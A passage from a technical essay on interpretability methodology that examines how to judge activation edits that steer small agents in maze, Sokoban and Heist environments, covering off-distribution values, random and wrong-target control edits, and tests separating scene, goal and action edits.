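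Grant and colleagues then move the edited activations to the nearest point among the averages of natural A activations. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that leaving the normal range caused it. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network doesn't classify it as A even though it lies halfway between the two natural A inputs. An average of natural activations may itself be unnatural, so an edit that fails after this correction might have worked at a point that really occurs in the network. The stronger evidence in the example is that *u*₃ is on, which a researcher can check directly.

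An off-distribution edit may also have effects that the test situations don't reveal. In an extension of the same network, an added context input can produce a third output, "C". The edited network produces C when the context value is above 0.75, whereas the unedited network never produces it for values below 1. Anyone who tested the edit only with low context values would think it did nothing except turn B into A. Similarly, an edit to a maze agent could redirect the mouse properly in the tested mazes but send it somewhere strange in others.

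Grant and colleagues built these networks by hand to show what is possible. They also trained small networks on synthetic data and fitted directions for editing them. None of the networks, hand-built or trained, was an agent. Across 30 fits, the further the edits moved activations from the natural ones, the worse the edits worked on data unlike that used for fitting (R² = 0.73).

### A direction that only seems to carry the cheese

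*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) earlier described a related pitfall that arises when a researcher swaps only the component of the activations along one direction.

A small change to the earlier toy network turns it into a hypothetical maze network. As before, *h*₁ is −1 or +1 depending on the cheese's side, and no later weight connects to it. *h*₂ is now always 0, but a later weight would still turn a positive value into a strong push to the right. Neither plays any role in how the mouse chooses its way. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *h*₁ *disconnected* and one like *h*₂ *dormant*.

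Now take the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 and copy the component along it from a maze with the cheese on the right, where *h* = (1, 0), into a maze with the cheese on the left, where *h* = (−1, 0). The components are 0.71 and −0.71, so the edit is

*h*′ = (−1, 0) + 1.41 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The difference in *h*₁ set the size of the edit, but the change in *h*₂ made the mouse run right, so the result looks as if *v* carried the cheese's position. Copying both activations in full would give (1, 0) and leave the mouse's behavior unchanged. After the edit, the component along *v* has a value that occurs in a real maze, so its percentile looks normal, and only the value of *h*₂ reveals the problem.

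Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the right name at the end of sentences about one person giving something to another. The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for the right name an edit removed, where 100% meant that no preference remained on average. In one layer, swapping along a direction optimised for this effect removed 46.7%, although swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. When they deleted the part of the direction in the next matrix's null-space, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction elsewhere in the model, where earlier work had led them to look for this information, the same deletion reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

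Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly inside the null-space of the next layer, so a good direction will often have a null-space part too. They say the deletion test would therefore reject good explanations, and they try to show this on a three-activation network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. The network computes *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so *h*₃ carries the signal. They calculate that an edit along *h*₃ keeps only 20% of its effect after the deletion.

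That figure depends on the length of the vector used for the swap. Deleting part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues swap along the shortened vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length 1. When rescaled to length 1, the remaining part of *h*₃ keeps the entire effect, but so does the remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction. The deletion test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates exchanges the two directions' roles.

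Two other objections in the reply by Wu and colleagues also apply to agents. They say the 46.7% edit failed to find anything, because it changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three edits of that size together would change the answer. A study of an agent should report both the shift in action probabilities and the share of moves that changed. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual knowledge that fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted to one maze would be suspect for the same reason.

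Even small agents have many dimensions in which this kind of error can occur. In the DRC network of Taufeeque and colleagues, the last recurrent layer passes 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 activations to 256 units that lead to the move. At least 2,944 of the 3,200 dimensions therefore can't affect the current move, although they may affect later ones through the network's memory. Directions from probes are probably safer than directions optimised to change behaviour. Training a probe with a penalty on large weights tends to keep its weights small on activations that never vary, whereas optimising for behaviour favours dormant activations with strong effects.

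### The smallest edit that reaches a chosen score

Taufeeque and colleagues use a formula that limits the damage from their edits by changing the activations as little as possible. To derive it, let *d* be the change, so that *h*′ = *h* + *d*. The score has to rise by at least the gap *g* = α − *h*·*p*, where *p* is the probe's weight vector. If *g* is zero or negative, no change is necessary. Otherwise, *d* must satisfy *p*·*d* ≥ *g*.

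For any two vectors, *p*·*d* is at most ‖*p*‖‖*d*‖, and it reaches that limit only when *d* points the same way as *p*. The edit must therefore have a length of at least *g*/‖*p*‖, and the only edit of exactly that length is *d* = *g*·*p*/‖*p*‖². Together, the two cases give

*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h*·*p*)/‖*p*‖².

As an example with invented numbers, let *p* = (3, 4) and *h* = (−1, 2), so the score is *h*·*p* = 5. With α = 30, the gap is 25. ‖*p*‖² is also 25, so *h*′ = *h* + *p* = (2, 6), and its score is 6 + 24 = 30.

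Whether 30 is a reasonable score depends on how much the score varies in normal runs. Let μ be the mean score and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The score's standard deviation is then σ = √(*p*ᵀΣ*p*), and a score of α lies (α − μ)/σ standard deviations from the mean. Suppose μ = 0 and the two activations are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then σ = 5, and a score of 30 is six standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, a score that high occurs about once in a billion draws. If the activations instead have standard deviations of 5, σ is 25 and a score of 30 is ordinary. If they have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, σ falls to 1.8 and 30 is more than sixteen standard deviations above the mean.

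Taufeeque and colleagues used α = 30 for box directions and for the next target, 10 for agent directions, and 40 for the next box. These values changed the agent's actions most often, but they may lie outside the normal range. An appendix describes the probes as logistic, and a logistic score of 30 corresponds to odds of about ten trillion to one. A well-calibrated probe that makes as many errors as the one for box directions would rarely give such odds, so 30 is probably far above its usual output. Only the distribution of the probe's scores on unedited runs could confirm this. The direction edits also set the competing scores to zero, so they may create an abnormal combination of scores even if each score occurs separately in unedited runs.

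"Smallest" also refers to ordinary distance, which ignores how much each activation normally varies. Suppose *h*₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and *h*₂ one of 0.1, with no correlation. Adding (3, 4) then moves *h*₂ by 40 standard deviations. A researcher could instead use the change

*d* = (α − *h*·*p*) · Σ*p*/(*p*ᵀΣ*p*),

which relies mostly on activations that vary a lot. Here it gives (8.2, 0.11), or about 8 standard deviations for *h*₁ and 1 for *h*₂, and reaches the same score. It is the least abnormal edit that does so if we measure distance in standard deviations and allow for correlations. Its size on that scale is (α − *h*·*p*)/σ, about 8.3 in this case. If this number is large, no choice of direction will keep the edit in the normal range, and the researcher has to lower α.

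### Edit strength in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues multiplied their probe vectors by a strength α, so α is not comparable with the target scores above. The levels offered a short and a long route, and an edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long one. As α increased, the success rate rose and then fell. They also varied how many squares of the long route they edited, from none to three. Editing more squares helped when α was low and hurt when it was high.

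Their explanation is that a weak edit doesn't change the represented plan enough, while a strong one pushes the activations off-distribution, and editing extra squares pushes them further. This fits both results. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise report that a high α can destabilise their agent and cause random actions. But neither study bases its explanation on a measured distance from normal activations. A high α might also redirect the agent as intended but impair its general ability to solve levels. An agent that takes the long route and then fails to finish the level counts as a failure, just like one that ignores the edit. Counting separately how often the agent starts along the long route and how often it solves the level would help distinguish these cases.

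A researcher who chooses the α at the peak of the curve, where behaviour is best, could easily push activations outside their normal range, even if behaviour collapses only at a higher α.

### Offsets, patches and zeros in Heist

Some of the most striking edits of a small agent come from the Heist network. Its researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put a key or the gem in each of the four arms. Left alone, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of runs, in keeping with the order in which it had learned to collect them. The researchers then added one constant to every activation in a layer:

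| Layer | Constant added | Object the agent went for | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93 |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94 |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52 |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75 |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2 |

In the first layer, conv1a, the best constant sent the agent to the gem in 50% of runs. The agent still navigated well in most cases, though it more often collected nothing when the constant was extreme.

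During normal play, channels in conv4a are strongly negative around objects that the agent still has to collect, and the values rise towards zero once it has collected them. In one channel, the mean went from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The researchers therefore suggest that adding a positive constant imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

That accounts for the move from blue to green, and a shift of 4.8 is well within the range that this one channel covers. It doesn't explain why a negative constant in conv4a, which should imitate an earlier stage, leads the agent to the red key. The researchers suggest a wraparound effect but are unsure. A real change of stage also isn't uniform. Collecting a key raises the values mainly around that key and by different amounts in different channels, whereas the edit raises every value, including those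 in channels that may hardly vary. A direct check would compare the constant shift with the average change in activations when the blue key really disappears. If the two point in very different directions, the edit still changes the agent's behavior, but probably through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses.

The same group also set one channel at one location to a chosen value, in a maze where the path forked towards all four objects. Different values sent the agent to different objects, as if the size of the activation encoded the target. But most of the successful values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. If the agent almost never produces those values, it can't be relying on them to choose its target in ordinary play. The researchers accept this and describe these edits as a study of the structure in the weights.

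The researchers rely more on a third experiment, in which they set the activations in three of the maze's four arms to zero without changing the maze. The agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of runs. When they moved the objects around, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects were there. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The researchers argue that zero is within the normal range of activations, so this result is better evidence of how the network works.

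A single zero is close to common values, because activations approach zero wherever the agent has nothing left to do, but a block of zeros can be unusual even when each zero is not. In normal play, near-zero values appear after an object has gone, whereas the experiment puts exact zeros around an object that is still in the picture and stops them at the edge of a rectangle that the researchers drew. A patch of 3 × 3 cells across 13 channels contains 117 values. If each were close to zero half the time and they varied independently, all 117 would be close to zero about once in 10³⁵ cases. Real activations are strongly correlated, so the true probability could be vastly higher, but it can't be worked out from the percentile of a single zero.

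The clamping result is still the best of the three, because it involves no extreme values and has the same effect wherever the objects are. A more natural version would replace the zeros in each arm with the activations that the same network computes when that arm's object is absent. If the agent avoided those arms as reliably as it does with zeros, the objection to the zeros would be much weaker.

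### How to measure the departure

The easiest thing to report is each edited value's percentile among the same channel's values in unedited runs. Where possible, those runs should match the situation of the edit, because a value may be common on the cheese's square but never seen inside a wall. The check is worth repeating one layer later, on activations that the researcher didn't edit. That would have revealed *u*₃ in Grant's example, and Grant and colleagues recommend checking which units an edit switches on.

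To detect abnormal combinations of activations, a researcher can measure the distance from each edited set to the nearest natural one and compare it with the typical distance from a natural set to its nearest neighbour in another maze. However, measuring distance over a whole layer can hide an abnormal edit. If the nearest neighbour in the maze network's 32,768-activation layer is usually 100 units away, writing a value 20 units too high into one cell would raise the distance to only √(100² + 20²) ≈ 102. It is better to measure distance over only the edited cells and their immediate surroundings, including the other channels there.

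Grant and colleagues also try to determine whether a departure matters. They take the natural activations nearest to the edited one, find the few directions that account for most of the variation among them, and split the edited activation into a part that fits this pattern and a remainder *v*. If adding *v* to natural activations leaves the network's output unchanged, they classify the departure as harmless. They warn that the method is approximate and can miss effects that appear only in other contexts.

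The *Earth Mover's Distance* compares all the edited activations in an experiment with a set of natural ones. When the two sets are the same size, it is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each edited activation with a different natural one. Two samples of natural activations also have a distance above zero, so the result needs a natural-to-natural baseline. If the edit is supposed to move the cheese to a certain square, the natural activations should come from mazes where the cheese is actually on that square. The samples should come from separate mazes, because near-identical steps from one episode would make the baseline too small.

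A *dose-response curve* plots the probability of the intended move against the strength of the edit, measured in percentiles or standard deviations. The researcher looks only at the part of the curve inside the normal range. If the probability of turning right climbs steadily from 0.05 to 0.4 there, a further rise to 0.7 outside the range probably comes from the same mechanism. If it stays at 0.05 throughout the normal range and then jumps, the edit may have activated a mechanism that is normally inactive. The curve can also be flat because the edit changes too few channels. When eleven channels carry the cheese's position, a normal-sized change to one of them may be too weak to overcome the other ten. The researcher can address this by editing all eleven together by normal amounts.

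### What an off-range edit is still good for

Wu and colleagues regard unexpected effects of this kind as discoveries about the network, and for some purposes they are right. If a large value at any square of a channel draws the mouse to that square, the later layers can convert a position in that channel into movement towards it. A response this spatially organised is unlikely to arise by chance. The same weights process both extreme and ordinary values, so the edit is a good guide to what a more careful experiment should test.

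Some results are also hard to explain as malfunction. Bush and colleagues made 200 Sokoban levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of them unless it was given extra time before its first move. Adding the probe's vectors for a better plan let it solve such levels without the extra time. An edit that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to help it solve the rest of the puzzle. This suggests that the network used the edited activations much as it uses a plan of its own, though it doesn't show that those activations were normal.

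Strong edits are particularly useful for ruling out channels that might affect the agent's move. If setting a channel to many times its normal maximum never changes the move across a wide range of mazes, ordinary values in that channel are unlikely to matter much on their own. This inference can fail if the large value saturates a later unit or if the channel works only together with others. It is still safer than inferring that ordinary values affect the move because an extreme edit does. A goal-localization claim would have to rely on that weaker inference.

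## Comparing an edit with random, wrong-target and size-matched edits

An edit can keep every activation within its normal range and still work for a reason the researcher didn't intend. Suppose a maze forks towards two rooms, and a researcher writes a cheese signal into the cells for the right-hand room. The mouse then turns right in 70% of runs. It may be responding to the signal as cheese, but it may also turn right in 65% of runs without the edit, or any change of that size may make it avoid the left-hand room.

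An edit is *specific* if it has the predicted effect, comparable edits do not, and it preserves behaviour that it should not affect. Let p(none) be the base rate, the probability that the unedited agent makes the intended choice, and let p(control) and p(edit) be the same probability after a control edit and after the intended edit. Then p(edit) − p(none) is the edit's whole effect, and p(edit) − p(control) is the part that the control doesn't reproduce. In the example, the whole effect is 5 points. If a random edit makes the mouse turn right in 68% of runs, only 2 of those points depend on the specific content of the intended edit.

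### What each control rules out

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No edit | The agent would have done this anyway |
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Equal number of random channels | Changing this many channels has the effect, whichever they are |
| Right direction, wrong square | The vector has the same effect wherever it goes |
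| Wrong target | The edit diverts the agent, but not towards the chosen target |
| Navigation check | The edit damages the agent, which then drifts to the intended place |

The unedited runs need the same mazes and starting squares as the edited runs, because base rates can differ widely between mazes. The random-channel control is for edits to whole channels. Mini and colleagues use it when they swap activations between mazes.

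A wrong-target edit lets the researcher predict a specific behavior. If the researcher writes the signal into the left-hand room instead, the mouse should turn left about as reliably as it turned right before. With a random edit, the researcher can predict only that the edit will fail, and an edit can fail for many reasons.

A random vector of equal length is also less comparable to the trained vector than it sounds. In the 32 dimensions of one square in the Sokoban networks, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√32 ≈ 0.18 with any given direction, so the random vector moves the activations less than a fifth as far along the direction that matters. It also puts as much weight on channels that hardly vary as on those that vary a lot, so it may take the activations further from their normal range than the trained vector does. A random edit can therefore fail because it changes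 the relevant direction too little, or have an effect because it disrupts the network. A vector that the probe learned for a different label is usually a fairer comparison.

### Random vectors that reroute the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues used two sets of their two-route levels. The agent chooses a route for itself in one set and for a box in the other. On the squares of the short route, the edits add the probe's vector for "never", the label for squares that the agent won't step onto again, or won't push a box off again. They also add a direction vector pointing along the long route, either on the route's first square or on the box's starting square. In the control, all the vectors come from a probe with random weights and are scaled to about the same length as the trained ones.

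| Edit | Layer | Trained probes (%) | Random probes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent path | 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 60.9 |
| Agent path | 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 60.3 |
| Agent path | 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 71.0 |
| Box path | 1 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 24.7 |
| Box path | 2 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Box path | 3 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 | 76.5 |

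The figures after ± are standard deviations over five probes. All three agent-path edits had higher success rates than every box-path edit. However, the box-path edit at layer 3 showed the largest improvement over the control, because random vectors almost never worked there.

The random agent-path edits succeeded surprisingly often, about three times in ten. The agent takes the short route without an edit. An edit that only scrambled its play would not have led it to solve the level by the long route, so the successful random vectors changed its route but left it able to solve the level.

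The most likely reason is that these levels leave the agent only one alternative. The intervention adds the random vectors to the short route at every move. If they disrupt whatever marks that route as usable, the agent's ordinary planning can find the other route. In separate examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned box route during an episode, and the agent formed a new plan around it. A random vector on the short route may have a similar effect, even though it carries no information about the long route.

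The large standard deviations mean that the random probes' success rates varied widely. Success rates can't be negative, so in any set of rates with mean m and variance v, the highest is at least m + v/m. The best of the five random agent-path probes therefore had a success rate of at least 59% at layer 1, 66% at layer 2 and 69% at layer 3. For example, the hypothetical rates 0, 2, 12, 35 and 90% roughly fit the layer-3 figures.

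The average of about 30% therefore doesn't describe a typical random vector, since some did almost nothing and at least one at each layer worked in most levels. Five draws are also too few to estimate how common the effective vectors are. If exactly one of the five worked in most levels, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such vectors would run from about 0.5% to 72%. Drawing a hundred random probes and reporting how many matched the trained one would give a more precise estimate.

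The small standard deviations across the five trained probes show that probe training is repeatable, since all five learned from the same data and probably ended up with nearly the same vectors. They don't measure how much the success rate would vary in new levels, especially as the 200 levels in each set are rotated and mirrored copies of 25 designs.

Bush and colleagues also left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors. Success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for agent paths than for box routes. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance when it plans a route for a box.

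This result makes the high agent-path figures weaker evidence that the edits gave the agent a new route. Much of the edits' effect came from discouraging the old route, which is also the effect a random vector could most easily reproduce. The trained vectors still beat the random ones by at least 60 points, so their content mattered, but some of that content may only discourage the old route. The box-path edits depend less on blocking the short route, so they are better evidence that the network uses the direction vector as a direction.

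Wrong-square and wrong-target edits would help separate these explanations. The researcher could add the trained "never" vectors to the same number of squares as before, but away from both routes, which should leave the agent on the short route. Another edit could still change the long route's first square but use the vector for the opposite direction. If the agent still took the long route, the direction in the original edit would not have caused that choice.

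### Levels that the unedited agent never solves

Control edits are needed even when the unedited agent never succeeds, as in the "Cutoff" levels, the blocked-corridor puzzles mentioned earlier. Any success there must be due to the edit, but the edit may have worked by disturbing the agent's activations rather than by writing the intended plan.

Bush and colleagues tried three edits on these levels. The agent-only edit adds the vector for stepping into the corridor, on the square at its entrance. The box-only edit adds the vector for pushing the nearby box out of the way, on that box's square. The third combines the two. At layer 2, the agent-only edit was highly successful, while the box-only edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box-only edit did much better than the agent-only one.

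They suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If the agent plans to walk through the entrance, that check would make it drop the push that blocks the entrance. This plausibly explains the pattern, but the success rates alone can't confirm it.

The box-only result also shows that a control result from one set of levels may not hold in another. In the box-path levels, edits at layer 2 had beaten random vectors by 42 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Cutoff edits have no "never" vectors and the Cutoff levels pose a different problem. But a researcher who had run the random control only in the box-path levels might have assumed that box edits at layer 2 were specific in general.

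Cutoff levels need one further control, because the agent can solve most of them when it has extra time at the start. Any edit that delays the first push could therefore help the agent solve them. The researcher could count the moves before the first push in edited runs, then make an unedited agent wait for the same number of moves before it starts. If the edited agent solved many more levels than the delayed one, delay would not explain the difference.

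### Erasing equal numbers of channels

When researchers delete information instead of adding it, the most obvious rival explanation is that deleting more does more harm. Taufeeque and colleagues dealt with this in their 2025 study of path channels, the channels that hold the plan. They had classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, and could not interpret 21 of the other 37.

At each move, the edit sets a channel's value from the previous step to zero, and the network then recomputes it from the current picture and the other channels. This erases only what the channel carries over from earlier moves, and it keeps the activations closer to their normal range than holding the channel at zero would.

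| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9 |
| Random subset of path channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4 |

The first two rows differ in both the kind and the number of channels, so comparing them can't show which matters. The last two rows have the same number of channels, and erasing path channels still did about four times as much harm. The number also matters, since erasing the remaining 22 path channels raised the loss from 41.3% to 57.6%.

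Setting the same number of channels to zero doesn't guarantee edits of equal size. If path channels usually have larger activations than other channels, zeroing them changes the network more. Matching the subsets by the total change in activations would remove this difference.

The experiment is evidence about where the network stores information between moves, which is what we want to know about a plan. The 10.5% loss doesn't mean that the other 37 channels are unimportant to the agent's behaviour. They include the next-action channels, which had the strongest effect when edited directly. The network can recompute the next action at each move, so erasing its old value does little harm.

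However, the solve rate would fall if the channels carried anything useful from one move to the next. A wrong-target comparison would tell us more about what they carry. For example, six of the path channels mark downward box movements and six mark rightward ones. Erasing the downward channels should mainly disrupt plans with downward pushes, while erasing the rightward channels should mainly disrupt plans with rightward pushes.

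### Two routes to the same goal

In Sokoban, changing the agent's route can easily make the level harder or impossible, so it is difficult to separate the agent's preference from its competence. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, avoid this problem with a small grid world in which an upper and a lower route both lead to the goal. They trained the policy only to reach the goal, then tried to change which route it preferred. After a successful edit, the agent should switch routes and still reach the goal, without taking a much longer path.

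They look for a direction that makes the actions that lead to a wanted outcome more probable. For each action *a* in a set of sample runs, they compute the gradient of log π(*a* | *o*) with respect to the activations *h*, where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of the action given the observation *o*. They weight each gradient by the score of the run that followed, which is positive for the upper route and negative for the lower one, and average the results into one vector. Adding this vector should steer the agent toward the upper route, and subtracting it should steer the agent toward the lower one.

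They compared this edit with a random edit and several existing methods, one of which adds the average difference between activations on upper-route and lower-route runs. They tuned the strength of every edit, including the random one, on separate validation runs.

| Edit | Upper route when steered up | Lower route when steered down | Path length when steered up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
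| Random | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Average difference | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| Policy gradient | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |

The unedited agent takes the lower route more often than the agent edited with the average difference, which takes it 52% of the time. Without the first two rows, a reader might mistake that 52% for the edit's success rate at sending the agent down.

The average difference fails because it comes entirely from squares that the agent reaches after choosing a route. The policy has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever way the agent then goes, and the difference there is zero. The measured difference therefore reflects the route already taken and plays no part in the choice. The cheese-seeking maze network has no memory either, so comparing runs in which it went to different places would have the same problem.

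The policy-gradient edit passed the random, reverse-direction and path-length checks, but it also changed action probabilities away from the fork. Poupart and colleagues recorded the probabilities on each square for a version of the edit fitted to just one run along each route. On the starting square, the edit raised the probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. In the top right-hand square, where the agent has to move down to reach the goal, it lowered the probability of moving down from 0.93 to 0.75 and raised that of moving up from 0.05 to 0.19.

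The vector therefore seems partly to make the agent more likely to move up, even where this doesn't help it follow the upper route. A comparison with random vectors could not have revealed this. Poupart and colleagues themselves warn that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector means.

The same study has a random control that matches more than length. In a football game, the researchers tried to make a team that rarely passes complete more passes. They set the edits' strengths so that each changed the team's action probabilities by about the same amount, a KL divergence of roughly 0.1. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Going from an even choice between two actions to one of 72 to 28 gives a value of about 0.1.)

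The team completed an average of 6.0 passes per match without an edit, 5.6 with a random edit and 29.8 with the policy-gradient edit. The random edit changed the team's play by about as much overall, so the extra passes depended on the direction of the change. Matching edits by their effect on play is a stricter test than matching them by length, because a random vector of equal length may hardly affect the agent's actions.

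It is less clear whether the edit harmed the rest of the team's play. The team's average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but it varied too much between matches to tell. A navigation check that covers only a few runs has the same weakness.

### A test that the unedited network also passes

A success criterion can be so lenient that an edit passes without having any effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports such a case in a network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The network is not an agent, but the paper's tests are stricter than most tests on agents.

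The network has a hidden state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen edit it once, to change the velocity of one disc, and then let the network predict the next twelve steps without new observations. The edit lies in a four-dimensional subspace and is computed with a simple formula from the discs' current state and the requested change. To pass, the prediction must match a simulation in which the disc had the new velocity. The edit must also leave the other velocities and the positions nearly unchanged at first, and the later motion must obey the simulation's physics.

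The researchers fixed the procedure and its pass marks before testing it on three newly trained networks. At least 80% of cases had to pass, both when the discs stayed apart and when the original motion included a collision.

| Network | No collision (%) | Collision (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Second | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Third | 71.1 | 97.3 |

Two of the three networks passed both tests, which met the standard Liu and Chen had set. A random edit of equal length did not pass in any of them. The other controls, including no edit, an edit to the wrong disc and an edit at the wrong time, also behaved as they should. In a later experiment that changed both velocity components of one disc, Liu and Chen added a "wrong-vector" control, which changed the right disc by the right amount but in the wrong direction. The maze equivalent would be a cheese signal of normal strength at an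 equally distant but wrong square.

When they tried to change a disc's position instead of its velocity, the main test did not distinguish the intended edit from a random edit of equal length or from no edit at all. Each passed in all three development networks, at each of three sizes of shift. None of the networks passed the specificity tests, which included an edit to the wrong disc.

The pass mark was probably too lenient for such small shifts. Liu and Chen divide each error by the typical spread of that coordinate, which is between 0.56 and 0.69 for positions. A network that ignored the largest shift, 0.20, would therefore have an error of 0.29 to 0.36 in the edited coordinate. In the velocity tests, the limit on the edited coordinate's error was 0.39 without a collision and 0.47 with one. If similar limits applied to positions, a network could ignore the edit and still pass.

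In a maze, if a researcher moves the cheese signal by two squares in a distant corner, the mouse's first ten moves may be correct for both the old and new positions. Scoring those moves would give a high success rate with or without the edit. The test should count only the moves on which the two positions require different actions.

### Whether the edit changed anything else

An edit can outperform every control edit and still change information it wasn't meant to change. *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit *complete* if it fully changes the targeted property of a representation, and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. Completeness in this sense is narrower than the claim that certain activations are everything the policy uses to seek a goal, and selectivity here is different from selectivity in a probe's control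 task.

A researcher can measure both properties in Sokoban before the agent makes its next move. After the vector for "push right" is added, a second, separately trained probe could check whether the square now carries that label. Other probes could check the positions of boxes and walls and the plans for other boxes. Suppose the edit changes the target label in 90% of cases but also changes the network's representation of the box's position in 30%. The agent might then take the intended route because of the error about the box. Random vectors would do little to expose this problem, since most of them change neither the label nor the represented box position in the required way.

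Edits based on probes are especially likely to be unselective, because a probe also gives weight to channels that are only correlated with its label. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as the reason that edits with the earlier Sokoban probes changed the agent's move less often than direct edits to path channels did. A stronger probe edit is more complete, but it also makes larger unwanted changes to the correlated channels.

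In a recurrent network, an edit's measured selectivity also depends on when it is measured. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to their network's updates and found that only 1.6 to 2.8% of the edited subspace's influence stayed inside it after one step. The rest had spread through the hidden state. Much of this spread is a proper consequence of the edit, because a disc with a new velocity will soon have a new position and may hit the other disc at a different time. Strict selectivity therefore applies only immediately after the edit. After that, the right comparison is with a run in which the same change really happened, and an effect is unwanted only if it is absent from that run.

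## Whether an edit changed the goal, the perceived scene or the next action

Even if an edit stays within the normal range and beats every control edit, it may be unclear what it changed. Suppose the edit sends the mouse into the right-hand room. It may have changed the *scene* the network represents, so that later layers respond as if the cheese were on the right. It may have changed the *goal*, so that the mouse heads for something other than the cheese. Or it may have forced the next *action*, pushing the mouse right at each step without changing anything the network represents about cheese or rooms.

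Scene, goal and action edits are easiest to tell apart in an idealised network with separate stages. The network first computes a scene *s*, which records the walls, the mouse and the objects. A goal *k* specifies the kind of object to look for, and finding that object in *s* gives a target square *t*. The network then chooses the move *a* that starts the shortest path to *t*. A scene edit changes *s*, a goal edit changes *k*, and an action edit changes *a*. A trained network need not have these stages, and the maze network may have nothing that corresponds to *k*.

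### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a mouse is on square 5 of a nine-square corridor, with cheese on square 2 and a star on square 8. If it seeks cheese, it goes left. An edit could make it go right by moving the cheese signal to square 8, changing the goal to the star, or raising the probability of moving right.

One test swaps the two objects and leaves each edit unchanged. The goal edit then sends the mouse left, to the star's new square, while the other two still send it right. A second test puts the objects back and starts the mouse on square 9. The action edit holds it against the end wall, while the other two bring it back to square 8. Across the two tests, each edit produces a different pattern.

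| Test | Scene edit | Goal edit | Action edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start square moves | Mouse heads for the same place | Mouse heads for the same place | Mouse makes the same moves, wherever they lead |
| Wall added on the route | Mouse takes a detour | Mouse takes a detour | Mouse walks into the wall |
| Edit stops | Effect ends once the network processes the picture again | Effect can last if the network stores its goal | Effect ends with the next move |
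| Two objects swap places | Mouse goes to the same place | Mouse follows the object | Mouse makes the same moves |

Moving the start or adding a wall reveals an action edit, because the mouse will adapt its moves only if it is heading for a place. Swapping the objects distinguishes a goal edit from a scene edit. Stopping the edit is informative only if the network has memory. The maze network has none, so the direct effect of any edit ends immediately. The Sokoban agent has memory, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it usually forms a better plan once the editing stops.

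The edit has to stay the same throughout these tests. If researchers recompute it for each new maze or square, an edit that changes only the next action can pass all of them.

### The cheese vector

In 2023, Mini and colleagues computed a *cheese vector* for each maze. They ran the network with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first in the layer that contains the eleven cheese channels. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations, whatever square the mouse was on. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy somewhat incoherent.

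On the starting square, the edit is guaranteed to reproduce the activations the network computes without cheese. If *h* is the activations with cheese and *h*₀ the activations without it, then *h* − (*h* − *h*₀) = *h*₀. Mini and colleagues point out that this no longer holds once the mouse has moved, so the edit is not trivial.

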